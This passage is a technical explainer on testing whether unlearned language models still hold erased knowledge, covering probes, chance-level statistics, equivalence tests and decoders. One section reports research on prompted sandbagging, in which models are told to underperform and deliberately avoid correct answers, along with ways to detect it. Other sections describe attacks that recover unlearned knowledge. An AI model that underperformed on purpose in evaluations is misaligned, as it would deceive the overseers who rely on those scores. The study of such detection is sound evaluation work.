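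The high reference scores may not carry over to facts about people. Features learned from ships and birds help a network recognize airplanes, but knowing about other novelists may not help a model work out that Brenwick played the cello. Yu and colleagues included one text dataset, made up of Yahoo Answers questions sorted by topic, and the probe on the retrained network scored only 53.7 per cent on it. The reference score is probably further above chance for a broad field such as biology, where a model can reason from general knowledge. A similar effect may help explain why probes on unlearned code models could still tell old function calls from new ones.

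### An audit measured in bits

The audit by Goel and colleagues compares the original language model with the unlearned one through partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up what two sources reveal about the same thing. The two sources are the hidden states B of the original model and U of the unlearned model. The thing to predict, Y, is whether a text belongs to the forget set. The information has four parts:

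- **Unique to B**, which Goel and colleagues call unlearned knowledge.
- **Unique to U**, which only the unlearned model has.
- **Shared by B and U**, which they call residual knowledge.
- **Synergy**, which someone can obtain only by reading B and U together.

The information in each model is then

I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

They estimate the shared part by training one logistic probe on each model and pushing the two probes to make the same predictions. The table gives their results in bits for a Llama model on TOFU, and its third column is the sum of the first two. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

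| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

By the first equation, the sum should equal I(Y; B), the information in the original model. Every method started from the same model, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. Some of the differences between methods must therefore come from estimation error. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures, since it was the same for Gemma and Qwen models.

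Subtracting the reference changes almost nothing here, because none of the retrained models scored above 0.003 bits. These scores are surprisingly low, given how well probes on the retrained image classifiers identified the forgotten class. An independent replication would make the near-zero reference more convincing.

The figures also measure only membership, so a residual of 0.41 bits could come from the name Oda Brenwick, even if the model retains nothing about the cello.

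Goel and colleagues also tested whether the residual measure is associated with the success of two attacks. One briefly fine-tunes the model on harmless examples, and the other removes a direction linked to refusal from its hidden states. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for the other attack. A standard method of detecting training data from a model's output gave lower correlations, from 0.24 to 0.51. In the text, Goel and colleagues call the same figures regression coefficients, so their exact meaning is uncertain. If they are correlations, the residual measure accounts for between a fifth and half of the variation in attack success.

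This makes the measure useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that the attacks use the information the probes detect. Weak unlearning changes a model little, which could both leave the residual high and make the model easy to attack.

The same probes can also trigger refusals. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the original and unlearned models' probes give to a question being about the forget set. The risk score is

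½(p₁ + p₂)(1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

One question about a TOFU author had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17, which gives a low risk of 0.12. Another had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, which gives a risk of 0.82, so the system would refuse to answer it. With RMU, refusing high-risk questions raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. However, the provider must keep running the original model to compute p₁, and that model still contains the data that someone asked the provider to delete.

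### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even when a probe scores above the reference, the model may not use the information the probe detects. The Pythia-70M experiment supports this possibility, because the model kept reproducing its memorized texts after the researchers removed the direction that the probe used.

Gao and colleagues produced an even clearer case by applying the unlearning methods only to an image classifier's last layer, which left its hidden states unchanged. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.4 per cent. A probe could still read as much about the class from the hidden states as before, but the classifier no longer used that information to name the class. Anyone with the weights could still use it to train a new last layer and recover the class.

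A network's probe score is also a poor predictor of how easily it relearns a forgotten class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on it. A network unlearned with SSD had a probe score of 70.2 per cent and needed 25 to 35 passes, while the retrained references that succeeded needed 44 to 48. A network unlearned with Amnesiac had a higher probe score, 74.7 per cent, but did not reach 90 per cent accuracy in any of three runs.

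A more direct test of whether a language model can use the information is to change its hidden states and see what it writes. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned models on the authors described in TOFU, then trained them to refuse questions about two of those authors. A Qwen2.5-7B model's score on English questions about those two fell from 93 to about 3. Another language model graded the answers by checking whether each written answer and the true one implied each other.

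The researchers used authors from the retain set to estimate the typical change that unlearning makes to hidden states. When they shifted the hidden states the opposite way, the unlearned model recovered over half of the performance it had lost in English. A direction estimated only from English questions also restored some answers in the other four languages. They report a recovery of about 90 per cent for a Gemma model.

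This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the model wrote the answers itself, without a classifier. The direction could not easily have supplied the answers either, since the researchers estimated it without using the forgotten authors. Much of the knowledge was therefore probably still in the weights, in a form the output layer could use. Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, so the result does not depend on refusal training.

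The size of the recovery is less certain. The researchers tuned the strength of the shift on the forget set itself, so the figures are an upper limit on what this intervention can recover. Shifts in random directions also raised the scores, though by much less. The half that stayed missing on Qwen may be gone, or a different intervention might restore it. All the facts came from fine-tuning, so knowledge from a model's original training might behave differently.

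The main experiment also lacks a control model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A model that stops refusing will start guessing, and some guesses about an author's background will be right. Xiang and colleagues compare the unlearned model's hidden states with those of the base model, which had never seen any of the authors, and find that they still differ. But the base model had not learned the retained authors either, so some of that difference would remain even after perfect unlearning. A fairer control would be to train a model on the retained authors alone, teach it to refuse questions about the other two, and apply the same shift. Any correct answers it then gave would be guesses or inferences, and the tester could subtract them from the recovery.

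## How to read scores at and below chance

Guessing also makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that knows some of the answers can still score at chance if it guesses badly on the rest, or if it picks wrong options on questions it could answer. Without a never-trained reference, as with WMDP, testers usually assume that a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows a share k of the answers and each question has m options, its expected accuracy is

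a = k + (1 − k)/m

This is the earlier formula for the share of known facts, with the reference's score r set to 1/m. Solving for k gives

k = (ma − 1)/(m − 1)

For example, an accuracy of 40 per cent on four-option questions gives k = (1.6 − 1)/3, or 20 per cent.

### How much knowledge a chance score allows

If a model gets exactly 25 per cent of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right, the formula gives k = 0. But luck affects the score, which has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/1,273), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval for accuracy extends up to 27.4 per cent. At that accuracy, k is about 3 per cent, so the model could know about 40 of the answers.

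On a test of 120 questions, a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of 4 points, and the interval extends to almost 33 per cent. The model could therefore know up to about 10 per cent of the answers (k), or some 12 questions. Calculating from k to the score gives a similar result. A model that knew 12 answers would guess about 27 of the other 108 correctly, on average, and score about 39. It would score 30 or fewer only if it guessed no more than 18 correctly, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

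The formula assumes that a model either knows the full answer to a question or knows nothing about it. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question, but knew nothing else, would be right a third of the time. The formula would then give a k of 11 per cent, even though the model doesn't know the full answer to any question. The value of k also doesn't depend on which answers the model knows, so knowing twelve trivial facts about a pathogen would give the same score as knowing twelve steps of a dangerous procedure.

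### Failing to beat chance and matching it

A score that isn't significantly above 25 per cent doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, or that the sample was too small to detect one. On 120 questions, a model needs 39 right answers to score significantly above chance in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. A model that knows 6 of the answers and guesses the rest will reach 39 only about 19 per cent of the time, and one that knows 12 will reach it about 54 per cent of the time.

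This mistake has misled researchers who study unconscious learning. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, in which people get faster at searching displays they have seen before. The original researchers had often taken chance-level scores on an awareness test to mean that people had not noticed the repetition. *Regressive research* reports that when Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments with non-significant awareness scores, the combined scores were 0.16 standard deviations above chance (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average power of the tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would miss a real effect about four times out of five.

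No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. Patients with back pain start to feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, so a trial could use 9 millimetres as its limit.

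For an unlearned model, the limit can be based on the share of questions whose answers it still knows. If a developer will accept at most 5 per cent, and the model guesses at random on the rest, the highest acceptable accuracy on four-option questions is 0.05 + 0.95/4, or 28.75 per cent. The lower limit, equally far below chance, is 21.25 per cent. The model passes TOST at the 5 per cent significance level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy lies between the two limits.

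| Questions | Score | 90 per cent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,273 | 25% | 23.0% to 27.0% | Pass |
| 120 | 25% | 18.5% to 31.5% | Fail |

The test needs about 1,140 questions to give even a model that guesses every answer an 80 per cent chance of passing, so 120 questions are far too few for a tolerance this small.

The tester should set the tolerance before seeing any scores, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that the model meets. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, and notes that earlier unlearning studies appear not to have used TOST for claims of equivalence. The researchers chose 5 points because scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points, and they say that a smaller difference would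 not matter to an attacker. However, random variation is a poor guide to harm. On a four-option test, a model would score 5 points above chance if it knew 6.7 per cent of the answers, or about 85 of WMDP's biology questions, and guessed the rest.

TOFU's forget quality counts any p-value above 0.05 as a match with the reference model, but it is not an equivalence test. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that it measures how detectable a difference is, not how large. When the task is to forget 2 TOFU authors (40 questions), the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must reach about 0.30 before p falls below 0.05. With 10 authors (200 questions), a gap of 0.14 is enough. A method that leaves a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass the smaller task and fail the larger one. Every method in that study scored worse on the larger task,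 possibly in part because the test has more power there.

### Knowledge that cancels out in the average

Even on a long test, a model that knows many of the answers can score at chance if unlearning makes it choose the wrong option for some of them. Suppose a model knows 40 of the answers on a test of 100 two-option questions. It chooses the right option on 20 of these, but unlearning has made it choose the wrong one on the other 20. It guesses on the remaining 60 and gets 30 right. Its score is 20 + 0 + 30 = 50 per cent, exactly at chance. The guessing formula gives k = 0 because it assumes that a model always chooses an answer it knows.

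The tester can detect this by asking every question again with the two options swapped. If the model's guesses are independent, the results will look like this on average:

| Questions | Right twice | Right once | Wrong twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 known and chosen | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 known and avoided | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 guessed | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| All 100 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 100 pure guesses, for comparison | 25 | 50 | 25 |

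The model chooses the same answer twice on 70 questions. Pure guessing would average about 50, and would reach 70 or more with a probability of about 1 in 25,000. The options have to swap places between the two attempts because a model that always outputs its top choice would give the same response to an identical prompt. If the model always chooses option A on the 60 questions it doesn't know, it will get each of them right exactly once. The 40 questions it knows are then easier to identify, because they are the only ones on which it chooses the same answer twice.

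Psychologists face the same problem when they average over people. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, simulated groups in which every person's true accuracy differed from 50 per cent but the group average was 50. They recommend combining a test of the average with a chi-squared test, which squares each person's deviation from 50 per cent so that high and low scores cannot cancel. The chi-squared test has less power when everyone deviates in the same direction, so they keep both. A tester could apply this to a model by replacing people with questions. But the simulations used at least 100 trials per person, and few questions have enough option orders and rewordings to give 100 independent results.

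A model can get a question wrong in both orders without avoiding the correct answer. For example, a model that had never encountered Oda Brenwick might choose piano over cello in either order because the piano is more common. The never-trained reference would make that error too, so consistent errors are evidence of avoidance only when their rate exceeds the reference's.

### What below-chance scores mean in people

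Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, over more than ten trials. Someone guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1 per cent, of being wrong ten times in a row, so the suspect almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

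Clinical psychologists call this approach symptom validity testing. In one widely used version, the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* notes that scores significantly below 50 per cent suggest faking. By the binomial distribution, someone guessing every answer would get 18 or fewer right about 3 per cent of the time. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a significantly below-chance score as the defining sign of faking.

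A chance score is much weaker evidence of honesty. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced-choice tests correctly identify about 95 per cent of people with genuine problems but only 40 to 60 per cent of those who fake them. About 45 to 50 per cent of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. In the paper's own experiment, 73 people did this while pretending to be red-green colour-blind. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish them from simulated guessers (area under the ROC curve 0.53). The number of switches between right and wrong answers worked better (0.69), because people who try to look random tend to switch too often.

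Counting switches would not work on a model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because its earlier answers are not in its context. Orthey and colleagues describe another pattern that might be more useful, from an earlier study by Frederick and Foster. Fakers in that study scored below chance on easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder. A tester could sort questions by the original model's confidence and check whether the unlearned model scores furthest below chance on those the original answered most confidently.

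Scores below chance can also have ordinary causes. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, warn that faulty equipment or a systematic error can produce them in hearing tests. In tests of language models, the answer key may be wrong, or the grader may count malformed replies as errors. A model that lacks the tested knowledge can also score below chance if the wrong options look especially attractive.

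Steffens and colleagues set their limits by treating a score as unlikely to be luck if the probability of getting exactly that score by guessing is 5 per cent or less. They apply this rule only to tests of up to 100 trials, and it would fail on a much longer test. On 1,273 four-option questions, even the most likely score has a probability of only about 2.6 per cent, so every possible result would count as significant. A tester should instead add up the probabilities of the observed score and all lower ones.

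### Inverted preference in models

A model can score below chance without intending to avoid the right answer. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the right answer, and they don't stop when it reaches the level of the wrong answers. The model may then rank the right answer below the others more often than guessing would. If the never-trained reference does not do the same, the ranking still contains information from the forget set.

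How much an attacker can gain depends on the number of options and where the model ranks the right answer. With two options, if the model is always wrong, the attacker can recover every answer by choosing the other option. With four options, if the model never ranks the right answer first, the attacker can rule out only the top-ranked option, and guessing among the other three raises the success rate from 25 to 33 per cent. But if the model always ranks the right answer last, the attacker can recover every answer by choosing the lowest-ranked option.

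An average just below the baseline is not enough to show inversion. In Dingeto's cybersecurity run, for example, recognition ended 0.08 below the baseline of 0.42, but its 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.45 includes the baseline.

### Telling models to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether symptom validity testing could detect models that underperform on purpose. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10 per cent. The preregistered criterion for success was that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject should score significantly below chance after an instruction to underperform.

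None did, and the lowest score was 15.6 per cent, for Llama on law. The instruction to do badly had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. It did affect Llama, which got wrong 35 to 70 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. But Llama's answers moved towards the middle of the list, and E and F made up 58 per cent of its answers, right or wrong. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 points.

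Cacioli also told the models to pick the least likely answer. Qwen's accuracy on economics then fell to 2.4 per cent, and Phi's fell to 3.0 per cent on economics and psychology. Both models could therefore identify many right answers and avoid them when told to do exactly that. But Qwen still got 12.0 per cent on law, and Llama stayed above 10 per cent in all four subjects.

A habit of favoring one answer position, like the preference for option A described earlier, can make a model score as if it lacked the knowledge being tested. An unlearned model might acquire such a habit without any instruction to underperform.

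The pilot kept the options in their original order, so Llama might have been responding to their content. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the options of 2,000 questions by random amounts. One condition for confirming a position habit was that Llama choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions. It did so on 37.3 per cent, and the preregistered result was ambiguous.

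However, the distribution of letters hardly changed. Llama chose E on 51.2 per cent of questions before rotation and 49.9 per cent afterwards, although the content at E was different. After rotation, its accuracy was 72.1 per cent when the right answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. This is good evidence that the model favours certain positions, even though it did not always choose the same letter for a given question before and after rotation.

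Llama also seems to have still been using its knowledge to choose right answers rather than avoid them. If the right answers were spread evenly over the ten positions, it chose E about 47 per cent of the time when E was wrong, compared with 72 per cent when E was right.

Cacioli proposes using normalized entropy to check how evenly a model uses the answer letters. It is 1 if the model uses all letters equally often and 0 if it uses only one. In the follow-up, Llama's normalized entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform. The evidence comes from one model following one explicit instruction, and Cacioli does not know how often the measure would raise false alarms.

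### A full case: forget-aware self-distillation

Chen and colleagues argue that a model that ranks the right answer last has only learned "anti-knowledge", which an attacker can reverse. Their unlearning method, forget-aware self-distillation (FASD), tries to avoid this inverted preference as well as retained knowledge. It trains a vision-language model using a frozen copy of that model.

To suppress the knowledge, FASD lowers the probability of the answer itself and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. In "Oda Brenwick played the cello", it would act only on "cello". For each token in the answer, let ρ be its log-probability in the model being trained minus its log-probability in the frozen copy. The loss for that token is

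−(2/β) log σ(−βρ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the NPO loss applied to single tokens.

To teach refusal, FASD has the model write its own replies to forget-set questions. It then trains the model's next-token probabilities to match those of a frozen copy of the model, with a prompt saying that it has no information about the person. The copy still has the knowledge, so if a reply contains the first half of a forgotten name, the copy tends to complete it. FASD prevents this by setting the probability of the tokens that would complete the name to zero before the comparison. For retained questions, it trains the model to match a copy that has the right answer in its prompt.

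Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same 120 forced-choice questions on which the original model scored 64.2 per cent. They compared it with steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a refusal direction to the hidden states of the last layer. The steered model refused 92.5 per cent of the questions, but when it had to choose a letter, it got 45.83 per cent right. The table shows how often the original and FASD models ranked the right answer in each place, where first place counts as a correct choice.

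| Rank of the right answer | Before unlearning | After FASD | Share after FASD | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 19 | 15.83% | 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 36 | 30.00% | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 36 | 30.00% | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 29 | 24.17% | 30 |

The right answer is not concentrated in last place, so taking the lowest-ranked option would not help an attacker. But it comes first less often than guessing would produce. The probability of 19 or fewer first places by luck is

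P(X ≤ 19) = Σ C(120, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75¹²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 19

which is about 0.011. Chen and colleagues instead used a chi-squared test on all four ranks and got a p-value of 0.091. Their test looks for any uneven pattern, so it has less power to detect a shortage in one particular place. The lower tail is the better test for someone who planned to look for that shortage, and there was a reason to expect it, because the training pushes the right answer down. Someone who noticed it only after seeing the counts should multiply 0.011 by 8, to allow for four ranks and two directions, which gives about 0.09.

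Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could not exploit the uneven ranks. The best fixed rule, such as always taking the second-ranked option, would be right 30.0 per cent of the time. They calculate a p-value of 0.473 after allowing for the choice of the best of four rules. An attacker who discarded the top option and guessed among the other three would be right about 28.1 per cent of the time.

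They have a good case that the gain is small, since discarding the top option would give fewer than four extra right answers in 120. But their claim of no detectable advantage is too strong for this rule. Discarding the top option beats guessing whenever the right answer comes first less than 25 per cent of the time, and the lower-tail probability of 0.011 is evidence that it comes first less often than that.

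Much of the shortfall probably comes from the order of the options, because accuracy averaged over all four positions was 27.7 per cent, which is close to chance. This doesn't establish that the model is only guessing. The top of the 95 per cent interval is between about 32 and 36 per cent, depending on how strongly results for the same question agree across orders. By the guessing formula, the model could still answer up to 9 to 14 per cent of the questions, or 11 to 17 questions, without guessing.

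The forgetting also carried over only partly to a test set with reworded questions and altered images of the same people. The original model answered 60.8 per cent of these questions correctly, and the FASD model answered 40.0 per cent correctly, even though it was free to refuse. The guessing formula gives a k of 20 per cent for the FASD model's score. Some of its correct answers may be good guesses from the photographs, and a never-trained reference would show how many.

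It is also unclear which part of FASD causes the low forced-choice score. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the part that lowers the answer's probability. But when they kept that part and left out the refusal training, the model still got 58.3 per cent right, not far below the original. When they did the reverse, it got 50.0 per cent. The large drop appeared only when they used both.

### Choosing the best layer of a probe

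Testers often try probes at many layers and report the best score, which can be above chance by luck. The artificial-grammar study, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fitted a probe to the input and another after each layer, and reported the largest test accuracy. If 32 layers contained no information about the answers and the probes' errors were independent, the best probe would score about 60 per cent on 100 two-option questions. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so luck usually raises the best score by less than this.

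*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, measured how much choosing the layer on test data inflates scores. When the researchers chose it on separate validation data instead, the best score fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In 9 of the 36, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output was actually worse. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed twelve layers per model, the average effect was smaller, between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task.

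Choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions can make an unlearned model look as if it has retained erased knowledge. Using the original model's best layer avoids this problem but could miss information that unlearning has moved to another layer. It is safer to choose the layer again for the unlearned model, using questions left out of the final score.

Shuffled labels provide a baseline for the whole procedure. The tester randomly reassigns the labels, trains the probes again and records how well they score when there is nothing to learn. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes for correct answers to medical questions. With shuffled labels, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached as high as 0.622. With real labels, the areas were between 0.710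 and 0.770, so the probes had detected a real signal. A best-layer result of 0.60 would have been unremarkable, even though it is well above the 0.488 average, because the best layer scored as high as 0.622 with shuffled labels.

One shuffle is not enough to show how much the baseline varies. The researchers behind *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples and hidden states with 8,192 entries. They shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and repeated the entire procedure each time, including the choice of how heavily to penalize large weights. A tester who reports only the best layer should also take the best layer from every shuffled run. If b of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

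p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data. It fixes a single test statistic in advance, so it does not need to correct for the number of layers.

### Checking that a probe could have succeeded

A probe that scores at chance on an unlearned model may just be a bad probe. The basic check is to train the same kind of probe on the original model, with the same questions and settings, as a positive control. If the probe reaches only 55 per cent on a two-option test of the original, a fall to 50 per cent after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Yong and colleagues ran this control on their image classifiers. The probe identified the forgotten class 98.2 per cent of the time in the original network, so their procedure could detect the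 class when the information was there.

A probe that works on the original model may no longer be able to read the hidden states after unlearning, so the tester also needs to probe the unlearned model on facts it was meant to keep. If the probe fails on those too, the unlearning method has probably disrupted the hidden states in general.

Even with good controls, a low probe score should be reported with a confidence interval and judged against a stated tolerance. After RMU, recognition in Dingeto's main run was only 0.04 above the baseline. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about −0.08 to 0.16, so the result would not pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05.

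## What a chance-level result leaves open

An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge even if the test is long enough, the controls worked, and the model's score is equivalent to chance. A linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries can extract, and both kinds of test cover only the prompts the tester tried.

### When no linear probe can succeed

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. For a truth probe, the average hidden state for right answers would have to equal the average for wrong ones. The theorem covers all convex losses, including the logistic loss described earlier.

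A convex function curves upwards, so its average over several inputs is never below its value at their average. The probe's loss is convex in its score, so the average loss on the right answers is at least the loss at their average score. Because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, that average score is also the score of their mean hidden state. The same holds for the wrong answers. If the right and wrong answers have the same mean hidden state, the probe's average loss can be no lower than if it gave every text the same score.

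The converse follows from the slope of the loss. Let π be the share of right answers, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers. The best constant guess gives every text a probability of π and has all its weights at zero. At that point, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is

π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If the means differ, this is not zero, and a small step of the weights towards μ₁ − μ₀ beats the constant guess.

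A small change is enough to make the means equal. The LEACE method does this while altering the hidden states as little as possible. For a label with two values, it removes a single direction. It removed 17 directions to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, an early language model with 768 entries per hidden state.

The theorem is about the true means over all texts of a given kind, but a tester has only a sample. The probe was trained on 800 texts about 400 novelists, with 4,096 entries per hidden state. Suppose right answers average one standard deviation higher than wrong ones along one direction, and random noise is equal in every direction. The best linear probe would be right 69 per cent of the time. But a probe whose weights are the difference between the two sample means would be right only about 54 per cent of the time, because those weights also include sampling noise from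 thousands of other directions. On 200 test texts, 54 per cent is hard to tell from chance. A positive control on the original model would not reveal the problem if the signal was much stronger before unlearning.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a developer has made the class means equal on a set of texts, a fully trained logistic probe will give all of those texts the same score. The area under its ROC curve on them is then exactly 0.5 by construction, so it is no evidence about new texts.

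### Equal means with the answer intact

A nonlinear classifier can be perfectly accurate even when the mean hidden state is the same for every answer. Suppose a quarter of the forgotten novelists played each of four instruments, and the model's hidden state at the end of the question has only two entries.

| Instrument | r₁ | r₂ | String instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Harp | −1 | −1 | Yes |
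| Flute | 1 | −1 | No |
| Trumpet | −1 | 1 | No |

A tester trains a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the instrument has strings. The mean hidden state is (0, 0) for both classes, so the probe cannot beat a constant guess. But the product of the two entries, r₁r₂, is 1 for every string instrument and −1 for every other instrument, so a nonlinear probe that multiplies them classifies every instrument correctly. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the label depends on whether the two entries differ.

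The theorem limits a probe's loss, not its accuracy. A probe with the score r₁ + r₂ − 1 classifies the cello, flute and trumpet correctly but not the harp, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. Yet its average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label for the harp. Training to minimize loss would therefore not select this probe. So when a trained probe scores 50 per cent, that does not show that every linear rule would do as badly.

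*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses the same four corners to show that a softmax layer with four classes can recover what a two-class probe cannot. If each instrument's logit is 3 times the dot product of the hidden state with that instrument's row in the table, the logits for Oda Brenwick, at (1, 1), are 6 for "cello", 0 for "flute" and "trumpet", and −6 for "harp". Softmax then gives "cello" a probability of 0.995. A language model's output layer has the same form, with tens of thousands of tokens as its classes. The model could therefore name the right instrument for every novelist while the string-instrument probe stayed at chance.

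Dividing the texts into groups can also reveal the label. Among novelists with r₁ = 1, r₂ alone separates cello from flute, and among the rest it separates harp from trumpet. A linear probe trained on either group would classify that group perfectly.

A study by He and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real data. They used LEACE on numerical representations of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. An attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An attack on the whole dataset, however, did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which might have suggested that the method had worked. The study did not involve language models, but a tester could make the same check on one by scoring a probe separately for each topic or type of question.

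Nobody knows how often unlearning leaves a fact in a form that only a nonlinear reader can use. Belrose and colleagues note that neural networks often represent features linearly, which would make a linear probe's failure more informative than the example suggests. They also conjecture that no edit can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the hidden state could hold the answer in an encrypted form that no practical reader could decode.

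### What a generative decoder adds

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned models with a much larger probe. For each layer, they copied the model's output layer and trained the copy to produce the correct answer from that layer's hidden states, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They trained on 80 per cent of the forget-set material, scored on the other 20 per cent, and stopped training after three passes in a row without improvement.

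| Benchmark | Model | Material | How they scored the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | 400 questions about 20 authors | Whether it implied the true answer |
| MUSE news | Llama-2 7B | 100 articles and 100 questions | Overlap with the true words |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice questions rewritten as open ones | A grade from 1 to 4 by a language model |

For almost every unlearning method tested on TOFU, decoders applied to the hidden layers recovered more of the unlearned information than appeared in the written output. On MUSE, the unlearned models' continuations of news articles had almost no overlap with the originals, but decoders recovered a significant amount of the wording from several layers. On questions about the news, decoders applied to the last few layers did better than the models' written answers.

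On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Yet its hidden states leaked substantially more through the decoder than theirs did. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes, on which RMU also did well, can miss what a model has memorized.

Each of the decoder's logits is a weighted sum of hidden-state entries, so the decoder isn't nonlinear in the sense of multiplying entries together. Its advantages over a letter probe are that it has a class for every token, reads a new hidden state after each word of the answer, and doesn't need the model to match an answer to a letter.

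The decoder is also large enough to learn the answers itself. An output layer has one weight for each pair of token and hidden-state entry. Llama-2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries, so its output layer has 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way letter probe. Initializing the decoder from the model's own output layer and stopping training early limit how much it memorizes but do not prevent memorization.

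The researchers describe splitting the data by question, not by author, which matters for the same reason. A random split would put about 16 of each TOFU author's 20 questions in training and 4 in scoring. The decoder could then learn an author's home town or favourite themes from the training answers and reuse them on the scoring questions.

Decoder results from a never-trained reference model would show how much this contributes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report none. The absolute scores therefore do not establish how much each model retained. The comparison between methods is stronger evidence, because every decoder was trained on the same answers. Still, RMU's hidden states may only have made it easier for the decoder to write plausible biology, and the multiple-choice accuracies come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

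Another of their results shows that a score without a reference can be misleading. In the repeated sampling on TOFU described earlier, the RMU model's leakage score was 96.7, above the original model's 84.3. Unlearning cannot have taught the model new facts about TOFU's fictional authors. The score might have risen because the model's answers were more varied, which gave them more chances to match by luck.

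### Wordings that the test did not use

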